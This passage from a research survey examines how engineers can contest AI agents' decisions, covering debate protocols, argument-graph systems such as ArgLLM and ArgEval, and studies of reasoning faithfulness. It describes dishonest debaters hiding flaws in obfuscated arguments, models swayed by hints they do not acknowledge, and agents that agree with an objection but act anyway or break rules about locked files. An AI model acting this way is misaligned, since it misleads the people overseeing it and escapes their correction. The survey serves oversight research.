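Another way to reduce the reading is to let two opponents choose which step to dispute. *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes a setup in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person judges which one won. In the server example, a second AI system would raise the objections and the engineer would be the judge. In a tree of 73 arguments, the two systems could follow a single line of dispute, and the engineer would read only three: the claim, one argument about it, and one reply to that argument.

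*AI safety via debate* compares debate with the classes above by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. If the judge answers questions alone, it can solve the problems in P. If one AI system supplies an answer with evidence for the judge to check, the judge can solve the problems in NP. If two systems take turns for a number of rounds that can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can solve the problems in PSPACE, which are all those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

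The sceptical question for preferred semantics shows why alternating moves helps. In a short debate, the engineer, as opponent, names an admissible set, and the agent, as proponent, replies with a larger one. The judge checks only these two sets, however many others exist. This works because a perfect opponent would name the most damaging set and a perfect proponent would find a reply if one existed. Longer debates add more moves and replies in the same way.

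The theorem therefore depends on both sides playing optimally. *AI safety via debate* describes these arguments only as analogies and states that machine learning isn't expected to solve every problem in PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits of the transcript a judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If a circuit of s simple logical operations can solve the problem, log(s) + 3 bits are enough, which is about 23 bits for a million operations.

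The number of bits in an engineer's answer doesn't measure the time it takes to find. One bit could record whether a log was running last March, but finding that out might take all afternoon. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) comes closer to measuring this time. It treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, and looks for protocols that consult it as rarely as possible. Its protocol is meant to be instance-optimal, meaning that it should consult the oracle close to the minimum number of times for each particular question, not just for the worst one. However, treating judgement as an oracle ignores the fact that engineers get tired and misread questions.

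### When nobody can find the wrong step

Following one path works only if the honest side can tell which path leads to the mistake. Suppose the agent divides "nobody needs this server" into 200 claims, each about a different program not using it. The engineer saw somebody use the server last week, so at least one claim is false, but neither the engineer nor the AI system on the engineer's side can tell which. If only one is false and that system picks a claim at random, it has a 0.5% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge examines a true claim and lets the shutdown go ahead.

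A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard subclaims, and the opponent may fail to find the flaw even when they know one exists. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* attributes to work by Barnes in 2020. Such an argument can look strong at every step. If it rests on 200 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 13%. A system that rates an argument by its weakest link would still rate this one as strong.

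*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the two sides' tasks so that the prover divides the question into subclaims and the estimator only assigns each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim to debate further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In the server case, the estimator could make the whole argument unlikely by giving each of the 200 claims a probability of 99%, without having to find the false one. To defend the argument, the prover would have to pick claims that deserve a higher probability and argue for them.

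The protocol needs a stability assumption, roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer to the main question. The 200 claims don't satisfy it. If each has a 99.9% chance of being true instead of 99%, the chance that they are all true rises from 13% to 82%. An estimator may not be able to tell 99% from 99.9%, so an honest prover could fail to get a correct argument accepted, and an unneeded server would keep running.

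Without stability, the protocol is therefore less useful, but an honest estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover's incorrect argument. For irreversible actions, rejecting a correct argument is better than accepting an incorrect one. An agent that wants its correct arguments accepted should rely on a few well-supported claims, such as a list of every program that has connected in the past year, rather than on 200 separate ones.

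*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who answer honestly and follow the rules of the task can still disclose information in the transcript that they shouldn't. If the objection to the shutdown is a confidential legal hold, two honest AI systems could settle the dispute correctly but reveal to everyone who can read the transcript that the company is under investigation.

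## Systems in which a language model writes the arguments

In the server examples so far, somebody had already turned the dispute into arguments, attacks and scores. A language model can now do this from ordinary text. In most of the systems below, the model writes and scores the arguments, and a fixed rule such as DF-QuAD computes the verdict. The rule always gives the same verdict for the same graph, so a person who edits the graph can see exactly how the edit affects the verdict. Vasileiou and colleagues also want each argument to link to the passage it came from, so that readers can check for invented evidence, which the rule can't detect.

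### From a claim to a verdict

Freedman and colleagues built a system of this kind called ArgLLM, short for argumentative large language model. It decides whether a claim is true:

1. One prompt asks the model for a short argument supporting the claim, and another asks for one attacking it. The model can answer "N/A" if it finds no valid argument.
2. In the deeper version, the model also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of those two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim.
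3. A further prompt asks how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0% to 100%. The answer becomes the argument's base score.
4. The claim gets a neutral base score of 0.5, or the model scores it as well.
5. DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and ArgLLM labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

When a neutral claim has only two arguments, one for and one against, the label depends on which argument has the higher score. For the claim "the server is unused", the model might give 0.8 to "the log shows no queries for 90 days" and 0.6 to "some servers work only a few times a year". ArgLLM would then label the claim true. An engineer who knows about the half-yearly report could raise the second score to 0.9, which would change the label to false.

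Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, which they adapted from existing question sets. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires combining several facts, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. For comparison, they asked each model directly whether the claim was true, asked for its confidence as a percentage, or had it reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought). The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o mini and, for MedClaim only, the larger GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between methods are still informative.

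| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim | MedClaim, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78 | 77 | 74 | 85 |
| Stated confidence | 79 | 74 | 71 | 82 |
| Chain-of-thought | 79 | 75 | 72 | 85 |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim, 2 arguments | 74 | 66 | 62 | 74 |
| ArgLLM, neutral claim, 6 arguments | 78 | 67 | 65 | 76 |
| ArgLLM, scored claim, 2 arguments | 81 | 74 | 71 | 83 |
| ArgLLM, scored claim, 6 arguments | 81 | 75 | 71 | 80 |

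ArgLLM performs about as well as chain-of-thought, as Freedman and colleagues conclude, but only in the versions in which the model also scores the claim. When the arguments alone determined the verdict, accuracy was usually several points lower. In the versions with a scored claim, accuracy was always within two points of what the model achieved by simply stating its confidence. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's own score for the claim, which enters the calculation without reasons.

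If the model gives "the server is unused" a base score of 0.9, the attacking arguments have to outweigh the supporting ones by at least 0.44 before the label changes. An engineer who objects can refute every argument for the claim and still fail to change the label, because the base score isn't an argument they can refute.

In an earlier example, a user corrected a verdict by lowering an attacking argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5. The claim came from StrategyClaim, and the language model was Mixtral, which is open. Freedman and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the mechanism and left tests with users to future work. The example shows that a correction can work, but not how often people would make the right one.

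Dejl and colleagues built this method into ArgLLM-App in February 2026. Before starting, the user chooses one of three semantics. They can move a slider to change an argument's base score, add attackers and supporters, or upload PDF documents for the model to use. They can also type new information into a chat, and the application can turn it into an attacker or supporter of the relevant argument. The chat would probably be easiest for an engineer in a hurry, but the model then has to identify which argument the objection attacks.

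### Corrections that carry over to later cases

A correction in ArgLLM-App changes only one graph. If the engineer saves one server by mentioning its half-yearly report, the model will still write new arguments for the server that closes the yearly accounts, and may repeat the mistake. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* with ArgEval, a system that writes general arguments once and reuses them for every case. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

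ArgEval first builds an option ontology, a structured list of the possible decisions. A language model extracted 179 treatments from four clinical guidelines, grouped so that, for example, two doses of radiotherapy appear as variants of radiotherapy. The researchers kept nine common ones. For each, the model wrote arguments for and against, scored them, and attached a condition to each one. One argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a brain area that controls a function such as speech or movement, or if the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of how well people can look after themselves.

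For a new patient, a model extracts the relevant facts from a written description. A program then removes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, along with any arguments beneath it. DF-QuAD computes a score for each treatment from the remaining arguments.

In the server case, the argument from 90 days of silence could include the condition that all of the server's jobs run at least once every 90 days. The engineer would have to add this condition only once. It would also protect the server that closes the yearly accounts, as long as the model correctly extracted each server's schedule.

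The test used 360 invented patients covering every combination of five characteristics, including age, tumour location and sex. An algorithm reviewed by an oncologist labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The researchers compared ArgEval with asking a model directly and with a version of ArgLLM that writes new arguments for each patient and treatment. The table shows the range across the versions of each method.

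| Method | Labels matched, gpt-oss-20b | Labels matched, Qwen3-30B | Output tokens, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 87.8% | 86.3% | 5.4–6.6 million |
| ArgLLM for each treatment | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 19.9–25.8 million |
| ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.6–2.3 million |

ArgEval's best version had the highest match rate of all, and it used about a quarter as many output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) as asking the same model directly. But only two of its 16 versions beat asking the model directly, and the average was 73%. Without labelled cases to test on, a company couldn't tell whether its version of ArgEval was good or bad. The token savings also depend on having many cases, because the model has to write the general arguments before it can decide the first one.

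The worst versions of ArgEval were those in which the model scored the treatment itself as well as the arguments. In ArgLLM, scoring the claim helped. The results probably differ because ArgEval fixes these scores before it receives a patient's details, and a treatment that is good in general may be wrong for that patient.

The measure of success is also lenient. A score counts as matching "recommended" from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5. If these ranges include their endpoints, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. A second measure guards against this by comparing the ranking of the treatments with the labels, and ArgEval's best version also did well on it.

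To demonstrate correction, the researchers took a mediocre version of ArgEval and a single patient, for whom it ranked two unsuitable treatments above a suitable one. For the first, high-dose radiotherapy, ArgEval's output included a correct argument that a lower dose is usually better for elderly patients, but the arguments for the high dose outweighed it, so the researchers adjusted the scores. For the second, surgery, ArgEval had the right argument against operating but didn't apply it to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions of two of the facts that the model had to extract. These edits raised the match rate across all patients from 80.1% to 87.8%, or about 250 more correct labels out of 3,240.

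This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to later cases, but the size of the gain is partly due to the design of the test. A third of the invented patients have a tumour in the thalamus and half are 75 or older, so a mistake about one such patient recurs in many others. The people making the edits also knew the system well and had the correct labels. An engineer's mistaken correction about servers could spread just as widely, so a company should test each correction on past cases before adopting it.

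### Argument maps in a chat

Many people meet language models in a chat, where questions aren't limited to claims or a list of treatments. Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026), in *Glassbox*, present a chat system that shows an argument map beside each answer. It can draw four types of map:

- Propositional maps link logical formulas by named rules of inference.
- Toulmin maps use Toulmin's parts of an argument.
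- QBAFs are the same kind of graph that ArgLLM builds.
- Bayesian maps start from prior probabilities and derive others from them.

Users can let the system choose the type of map. A program computes strengths only for QBAFs and Bayesian maps, which are the only types that users can edit.

Before the user sees a map, other language models judge it on points such as validity, completeness and readability. The user sets the number of judges, up to seven. If a majority doesn't approve the map, the model that wrote it repairs it and the judges vote again. After at most three repairs, Glassbox shows the map with the judges' votes and comments, even if the map has failed every vote. Nowak and colleagues haven't yet compared the judges' assessments with people's.

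Users can change scores and add or remove arguments, but can't edit the claim. The strengths update immediately. When the user submits the edits, the model receives a list of them with an instruction to adopt them or justify keeping its original map, but nothing forces it to do either.

In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request this month to review a paper. In the first map, the claim that the researcher should accept scores 40%. The researcher raises the score of an argument about having enough capacity from 0.6 to 0.9, which lifts the claim to 52%, and submits the edit with a note. The model adopts the edit but also drops an argument about other commitments, and the claim rises to 63% in the new map. The fixed rule produced the 52%, but the 63% comes from a map that the model rewrote. The rewriting helped the researcher here, but in a dispute about a server,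 the model could accept the engineer's objection and add two new arguments for the shutdown in the same reply.

Nowak and colleagues also tested whether drawing maps makes answers worse. They switched off the judges and compared each map type with chain-of-thought on three sets of questions: HellaSwag, about everyday situations; the multiple-choice part of HLE, about academic subjects at expert level; and StrategyQA, the source of StrategyClaim. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

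| Model and questions | Chain-of-thought | Propositional | Toulmin | QBAF | Bayesian | Automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HellaSwag | 90.0 | 88.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, HLE | 20.2 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 85.5 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, HellaSwag | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
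| Claude Haiku 5.5, HLE | 25.6 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, StrategyQA | 84.6 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.6 |

They find no systematic loss, which fits most of the table. Each set has between 563 and 1,000 questions, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance. The clearest exception is StrategyQA, where DeepSeek lost about five points with Toulmin maps and QBAFs. These questions depend on chaining several facts together, so weighing points for and against may suit them badly, although that makes the Toulmin result harder to explain than the QBAF one. The automatic choice avoided most of the loss.

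### Letting only people change the argument

Glassbox lets the model redraw the map after a correction, but GroundWork (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system for people who work with large sets of documents, does not. A language model first divides the documents into Toulmin's parts of an argument, each linked to its source passage, and this record then stays fixed. The person builds a separate working argument by copying parts from the record, writing new ones and drawing links between them. The model can suggest evidence, missing warrants or rebuttals, but a suggestion changes the working argument only when the person accepts it through an operation called PROMOTE.

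If the engineer loaded the company's tickets and server manuals, the model might answer the objection about the half-yearly report by suggesting that somebody moved the job last month. The suggestion would have no effect until the engineer accepted it. This protects the engineer only if they check the relevant ticket first, and people could accept suggested arguments as readily as Claude Code's users approve commands.

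The person can also mark a part as confirmed, questioned or rejected, or set a piece of evidence aside to see what remains without it. The count of supporting and opposing evidence updates at once, and GroundWork marks the model's earlier summary as out of date. The language model writes a new overall judgement from the revised argument, with no formal semantics to determine the verdict. GroundWork thus reverses the usual division of labour by having the model weigh arguments that the person controls.

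In one of the designers' worked scenarios, this exposes a hidden premise. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and GroundWork finds 16 items in favour and four against. Twelve of the 16 come from studies in mice. The claim depends on the results in mice carrying over to patients, which is not stated in any of the papers. GroundWork therefore displays this warrant and marks it as inferred. The researcher can then narrow the claim to mice. In the server case, "the log is complete" is a similar unstated premise.

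Vink and colleagues showed GroundWork to four experts (a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist) in guided sessions of about an hour. All four recognised the parts of an argument from their own work, although they put them together in different orders. The executive wanted AI to do "a lot of remembering, but not a lot of thinking". The lawyer pointed out that a supreme court ruling outweighs any number of lower-court rulings, and the immunologist gave little weight to papers without peer review. The links in the graph don't record such differences in weight. The data analyst worried about handing over the sorting of documents, since sorting them was also a way of learning their contents.

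The experts didn't use GroundWork for their own work, and nobody measured whether it made their decisions faster or better. The sessions show that professionals can understand the format and see a use for it, as the users of a system for correcting agents would also need to.

### Retrieved evidence, several models and argument schemes

A model that writes arguments from memory may not know the facts of a case. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) builds a QBAF from retrieved documents. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) objects that ArgRAG treats each retrieved chunk of text as a single argument. If one page of a manual is correct about a server's backups but outdated about its jobs, the engineer could only lower the score of the whole page.

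*MArgE* combines arguments from three small models, and a fourth model, GPT-4o mini, scores them. It can merge arguments that are similar in meaning, which should stop a repeated point from counting several times, but merging can miss arguments that rest on the same log without resembling each other. Merging lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, a small loss if it makes objections more effective. Letting GPT-4o mini score the claim as well raised accuracy by 13 points on average, so a large part of the performance came from a model's direct opinion, as with ArgLLM. With the claim scored this way, *MArgE* was more accurate than GPT-4o mini's own answers on TruthfulClaim (84% against 80%) and StrategyClaim (80% against 79%), but less accurate on MedClaim (73% against 76%).

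*ArgMed-Agents* (Hong, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses argument schemes to find objections. One model proposes a treatment, and another goes through critical questions, such as whether the treatment has side effects or whether there is an alternative. Each unsatisfactory answer prompts a new argument that attacks the old one, and a solver works out which treatments remain acceptable, much as in Dung's framework. On 300 questions from US medical licensing exams, GPT-4 answered 83% correctly with this method and 71% with chain-of-thought. Hong and colleagues conjecture that the model has made an error exactly when no treatment remains acceptable. This seems too optimistic, because a wrong treatment also remains acceptable if the models fail to think of the objection to it.

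### How often the arguments and scores are wrong

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, measured some of the mistakes that models make when they write argument graphs. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash the correct graph structures, drawn by people, for 112 short texts and asked it to add details, such as which argument scheme each argument follows. The model always used permitted values where the instructions listed them. For the schemes, the instructions only named a well-known classification, and the model gave 27 of 385 arguments invalid labels, such as the name of a type of attack. These errors affected 21% of the graphs.

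They also tested a model as a reviewer, the role that judges play in Glassbox. They planted one defect in each of about 400 copies of the graphs, such as a duplicate identifier or arguments that support each other in a circle. The reviewer found at least 96% of each type of defect in at least one of three attempts. But it also flagged 9.8% of the correct graphs, and for 6.2% of them its verdict changed between identical requests. It flagged graphs that contained exceptions more often, partly because it treated premises that block an argument as premises that support it. The engineer's point about the half-yearly report is an exception of this kind. An ordinary program found all the planted defects without false alarms, and took about a millisecond, while the model took nearly three seconds.

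These figures mostly measure a graph's form. Models also misread what people say, as GPT-4o often did when it classified debate moves in the PERSUASIO study. The error rate of verdicts determined by the arguments alone indirectly measures the quality of the arguments' content. For GPT-4o mini in ArgLLM, this rate was 22% to 38%, depending on the claims and the number of arguments. For the small models in *MArgE* in 2025, the lowest rates were 28.5% to 42%. These rates combine errors from false arguments, missing arguments and bad scores, and current models presumably do better.

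Scores also depend heavily on the method that produces them. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) tests ArgLLM with four scoring methods. One asks the model for its confidence, and the other three measure how well ten samples from the model agree. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on TruthfulClaim for GPT-4o mini with two arguments. It omits semantic entropy, a sampling method that didn't work with this model.

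| Scoring method | Neutral claim | Scored claim |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for confidence | 74.8 | 81.6 |
| LUQ (agreement and contradiction between samples) | 61.0 | 78.0 |
| Eccentricity (spread of the samples) | 51.2 | 72.2 |

With a neutral claim, the last method did about as well as tossing a coin. Asking for confidence was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 combinations of model, claims and settings. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the sampling methods, because Zhou and colleagues had to convert those methods' results to a scale from 0 to 1, which they think probably reduced accuracy.

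Zhou and colleagues ran each combination once, so their results don't show whether a model gives the same argument the same score twice. *MArgE* repeated its tests three times and found that accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points. But overall accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change, and an engineer needs to know whether a second run would reach the same verdict about this server.

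### What the errors do to the formal guarantees

DF-QuAD's contestability properties are proofs about graphs, so they hold even if the graph is wrong. In the earlier calculation, the shutdown had a strength of 0.75, and the engineer's objection that logging was turned off, scored at 0.9, lowered it to 0.39. Suppose the engineer types the objection into a chat, and the model records it as supporting the argument from the log, perhaps because both mention the absence of log entries. The argument's strength then rises from 0.8 to 0.98, and the shutdown's from 0.75 to 0.84. If the engineer insists and raises the objection's score to 1, the shutdown's strength rises further. The guarantee that a supporting argument never weakens the claim still holds, but the engineer's objection has strengthened the claim it was meant to weaken.

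The guarantees also don't always apply. They cover edits to a graph that otherwise stays the same, so they don't apply to Glassbox's second map, which the model writes from scratch. They assume that each argument has only one path to the claim. This is true of the trees in ArgLLM and ArgEval, but ArgRAG allows cycles, so the proofs don't automatically extend to it.

According to Bąba and Chudziak, existing systems compute verdicts from base scores and relations that nobody has checked. They propose checking graphs in stages, starting with the tools that are most reliable and use the fewest resources. A simple program would reject malformed graphs and any quotation that doesn't appear in the source. A solver would then translate the graph into ASPIC+, compute the grounded extension, and flag the graph if its main claim is defeated or undecided. Language models would review only what these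 tools can't decide, and people would settle the remaining doubts. So far, Bąba and Chudziak have tested the first stage and the model reviewer but not the solver.

The solver would be useful for agents because it could catch one that proposes a shutdown its own arguments defeat. It wouldn't catch the misrecorded objection, since that graph is well formed and supports the shutdown. The engineer could easily catch the error if the system first showed how it had understood the objection, for example "you say that the log was off, which counts against the claim that no queries arrived", and recomputed the verdict only after the engineer agreed.

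## Whether the argument controls what the agent does

Suppose the system has recorded the engineer's objection correctly, and the argument for shutting the server down no longer holds. This prevents the shutdown only if the agent's next command depends on whether that argument holds. Designers connect arguments to actions in three main ways, and the same objection has a different effect in each.

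### Three designs

When the verdict is computed, a program derives it from the arguments and carries out only what it allows. A language model may write the arguments, as in ArgLLM, but it has no role after that. When the engineer objects that the log was off, the program recalculates the strength of the shutdown. The result falls below the threshold, so the program does not send the command.

With after-the-fact arguments, the agent decides first and then writes its reasons. The engineer can refute the argument from the log, and the screen may show the shutdown as defeated, but the screen isn't linked to the command, so the server still shuts down unless somebody cancels the shutdown separately. The agent may also have decided for some other reason, such as the machine's name containing "test", in which case refuting the written argument doesn't address the cause of the decision.

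With model review, as in Glassbox, the language model receives the objection as text and decides again. It may keep the server on, explain why the objection fails, or accept the objection and find another reason for the shutdown. It may also agree with the engineer in its reply and run the shutdown command anyway. People who correct an agent by replying in a chat are using model review.

### How far "faithful by construction" goes

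Researchers who favour computed verdicts argue that the explanation can't misrepresent the decision. Freedman and colleagues compare ArgLLM to a decision tree, whose rules both explain the answer and produce it. Dejl and colleagues call ArgEval's argument graph "an inherently faithful explanation" of its predictions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses "faithfulness by construction" for a related method, in which a model translates a question into a program that a computer runs.

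The claim is true of the last step. If the graph gives the shutdown a strength of 0.39, the arguments and scores in the graph fully explain that number. But a language model chose those arguments and scores, and the graph doesn't record why. Suppose a ticket includes a remark that the finance director considers the server a waste of money. The model might then score the argument from the log at 0.9 instead of 0.6 and leave out a point on the other side. The remark doesn't appear in any argument, so the engineer can't object to its influence.

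The engineer can still correct this decision by changing the score or adding the missing argument, because the program will then recompute the verdict. People can therefore correct a computed decision even when they can't see what influenced it. But the same influence may distort the scores for the next server.

The verdict also can't prevent a shutdown if the agent has another way to turn the server off. An agent with general command-line access could run a maintenance script that stops the server without calling the solver. A company should therefore build the check into the server's control system, so that it blocks any shutdown not supported by an accepted argument.

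*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) compares computed verdicts with model review experimentally. Its tasks use a fixed rule to turn an intermediate structure into a decision. In one, a model fills in a checklist of which points a chemistry answer gets right, and the weights of those points add up to a grade. The researchers changed entries in the checklist and asked the model for the grade again. If the model relies on the checklist, its grade should change by a known amount.

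They tested 12 open models on four tasks. On three of the tasks, the models' decisions matched their own structures reasonably often, but the average rate fell by 18 to 23 percentage points when the decisions also had to match the structures after an edit. The largest model did worst at predicting the output of short programs. Its answer agreed with its own step-by-step trace in 74% of cases, but with an edited trace in only 17%. It could apparently work out the answer from the program and ignore the trace.

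When the model only had to pass the structure to a tool that computed the decision, the gap fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and task. Stronger instructions were much less reliable. Telling one model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth raised its score from 52% to 63% on grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

Models also followed an edit more often when it introduced an error than when it corrected one. The comparison is slightly uneven because the corrections covered only cases that the model had first got wrong, which were probably harder. Those are also the cases in which people have reason to object, though, so the lower rate is still a problem for them. Current agents may follow edits better than these models did, but a company has little reason to leave the calculation to a model when a program can do it.

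### Influences that the agent doesn't mention

Under model review, and with after-the-fact arguments, the engineer depends on the agent to report what influenced it. As Young recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models often fail to do this. When they added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, the cues changed the models' answers but did not appear in the models' explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

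Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. Sycophancy hints, such as the finance director's remark, suggest an answer that somebody else prefers. The overall acknowledgment rate for these hints was 53.9%. The exact rates depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

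A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. If an agent shows the engineer only its final argument, the real reason may be in the hidden thinking text. A system could search that text for influences missing from the argument and add them as premises.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that omitting a hint doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful, because any short account of a large computation leaves things out. In their tests on small models, the hint measure labelled at least 80% of explanations unfaithful. But for one of the models, at least half of the explanations they could check contained a step that the model had used, because its answer changed when they made it unlearn that step. Repeated sampling also brought out some omitted hints. With 16 samples,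 one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a professor's suggestion at least once, although extra samples hardly helped with hints in metadata.

This is a fair defence of the explanations, but it doesn't help the engineer much, because a true but incomplete argument still lacks the premise they need to attack. The sampling result suggests an easy precaution, which is to ask the agent for its reasons several times and collect all the premises it gives.

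### Changing a premise to see whether the action changes

A more direct test is to change a stated premise and check whether the decision changes. A tester could replace "the log shows no queries" with "the log shows 40 queries yesterday" and see whether the agent still decides to shut down the server.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small models chains of two to six lookups with invented words, so that the answers had to come from the prompt. They then changed one step in two ways:

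- They edited the written step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. For the model Qwen3-4B, the final answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases.
- They left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations at that step with activations from a run in which the step had a different result. The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases.

They conclude that text editing overstates how far the original answer depended on the written step. Part of the difference may come from the technique, because replacing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt worked in only 83% of cases. Engineers would object in text, so the higher figure is closer to what they would see, but the lower figure better indicates whether the step they object to contributed to the decision.

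An agent's reasoning also contains plans, and the agent can follow a plan even when the facts behind it have changed. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built an agent that moves files into an archive but must never touch a locked one. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the agent's reasoning between them. Given reasoning written for the unlocked version, the model Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, which it never did with its own reasoning. The reasoning therefore strongly affected the action. But when the researchers changed only the statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan at the end of its reasoning rather than the fact at the start.

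If a system for correcting agents changes "the log is complete" to "the log has a gap" but keeps the later sentence "so I should shut the server down", the agent may well shut it down anyway. The system should therefore delete all the steps after the corrected premise and have the agent redo them, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did in their text edits.

Giving the agent the correct facts isn't always enough either. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced Qwen3-8B's own reasoning with an accurate table of the locks, 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 6% when it used its own reasoning.

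Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied when an agent's decision forms. Their agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. In the median case, the choice stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where they could identify a stated choice, the preference had almost always settled before the agent stated it, by a median of 523 tokens. Much of the later text may therefore justify a decision that the agent has already made. But reasoning transplanted from another decision could still change the action, so the text can affect what the agent does.

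An agent that follows any reasoning it receives is easy to correct but also easy to mislead. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong rationale into an agent's reasoning for 400 choices between two actions in simulated household tasks. The original model followed the rationale in 81.75% of cases, and a model trained to judge actions critically followed it in 28.25%. The test used only wrong rationales, so it doesn't show whether the trained model would also resist a correct objection.

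Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on agents in everyday use. The experiments above used puzzles, grids and simulated tasks, mostly with small open models. Vasileiou and colleagues say that current argumentation prototypes also operate in constrained settings. The *SWE-chat* data show that developers often push back against coding agents, but they don't show whether the agents' stated reasons controlled what the agents did next.

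### Objecting to an agent that acts in many steps

An agent that retires a server may run dozens of commands, and an engineer can't argue about each one. Mirsky and colleagues point out that repeated approval requests are a burden, and that asking a person achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise to answer. They want an agent's choice between acting, asking and waiting to depend on whether it can undo the action and whether anyone is available. For the server, a company could adopt rules like these:

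| Action | When the engineer can object | What the agent does in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Afterwards | Carries on |
| Suspend the server | Before or afterwards | Tells the engineer, and keeps a restart ready |
| Delete the disks | Before | Waits for an answer |
| Cut off an intruder | Afterwards | Takes the most reversible step that works |

The agent should show its whole plan early, with the argument for it. The engineer can then object once to "the server is unused", and the system can hold back every step that depends on that conclusion. If the agent asks only about the deletion, the engineer may save the disks but miss an earlier step that cancelled the half-yearly job.

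When someone successfully objects to an action the agent has already taken, the effects need to be repaired as well as the decision changed. Restarting a suspended server doesn't produce the report it missed, so somebody also has to rerun the job. Once the server's disks have been deleted, an objection can only prevent future mistakes. Companies can delay irreversible steps such as deletion, but the delay must be long enough for someone to notice the error. If a company keeps a copy of the disks for 30 days, it will probably delete the copy before anyone misses a half-yearly report. Keeping the copy for seven months at $2 a month would cost $14.

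The correction also has to last until the agent needs it. The models that Mouseli and Moayedi tested use chat formats that, by default, remove the agent's earlier reasoning before each new turn. If an agent accepts an objection only in its reasoning, the objection is gone by the next command.

Keeping notes can also cause errors, because notes go out of date. In some tests, a later event locked a file that the notes had correctly listed as unlocked. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with the notes and in 10 without them. Fresh reasoning reduced the errors with notes to 21. In a repeat of the test, numbering the events also reduced the errors, from 26 to 13.

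A legal hold can likewise begin or end while the agent is working. The company should record it outside the model, with a date and a source, and have a program check it immediately before any shutdown. Otherwise the agent may miss a hold that is still in force or follow one that ended last year. A correction to a general rule, such as the 90-day window, can apply to other servers if it changes a shared set of arguments, as in ArgEval.

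### Using arguments to train an agent

Arguments can also shape what an agent learns to do. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from March 2026, presents a system called π-NoCCHIO. Its agent learns by trial and error while models of several stakeholders judge its conduct. Each stakeholder model contains arguments, the conditions under which they apply and the attacks between them. After each action, the system takes these steps:

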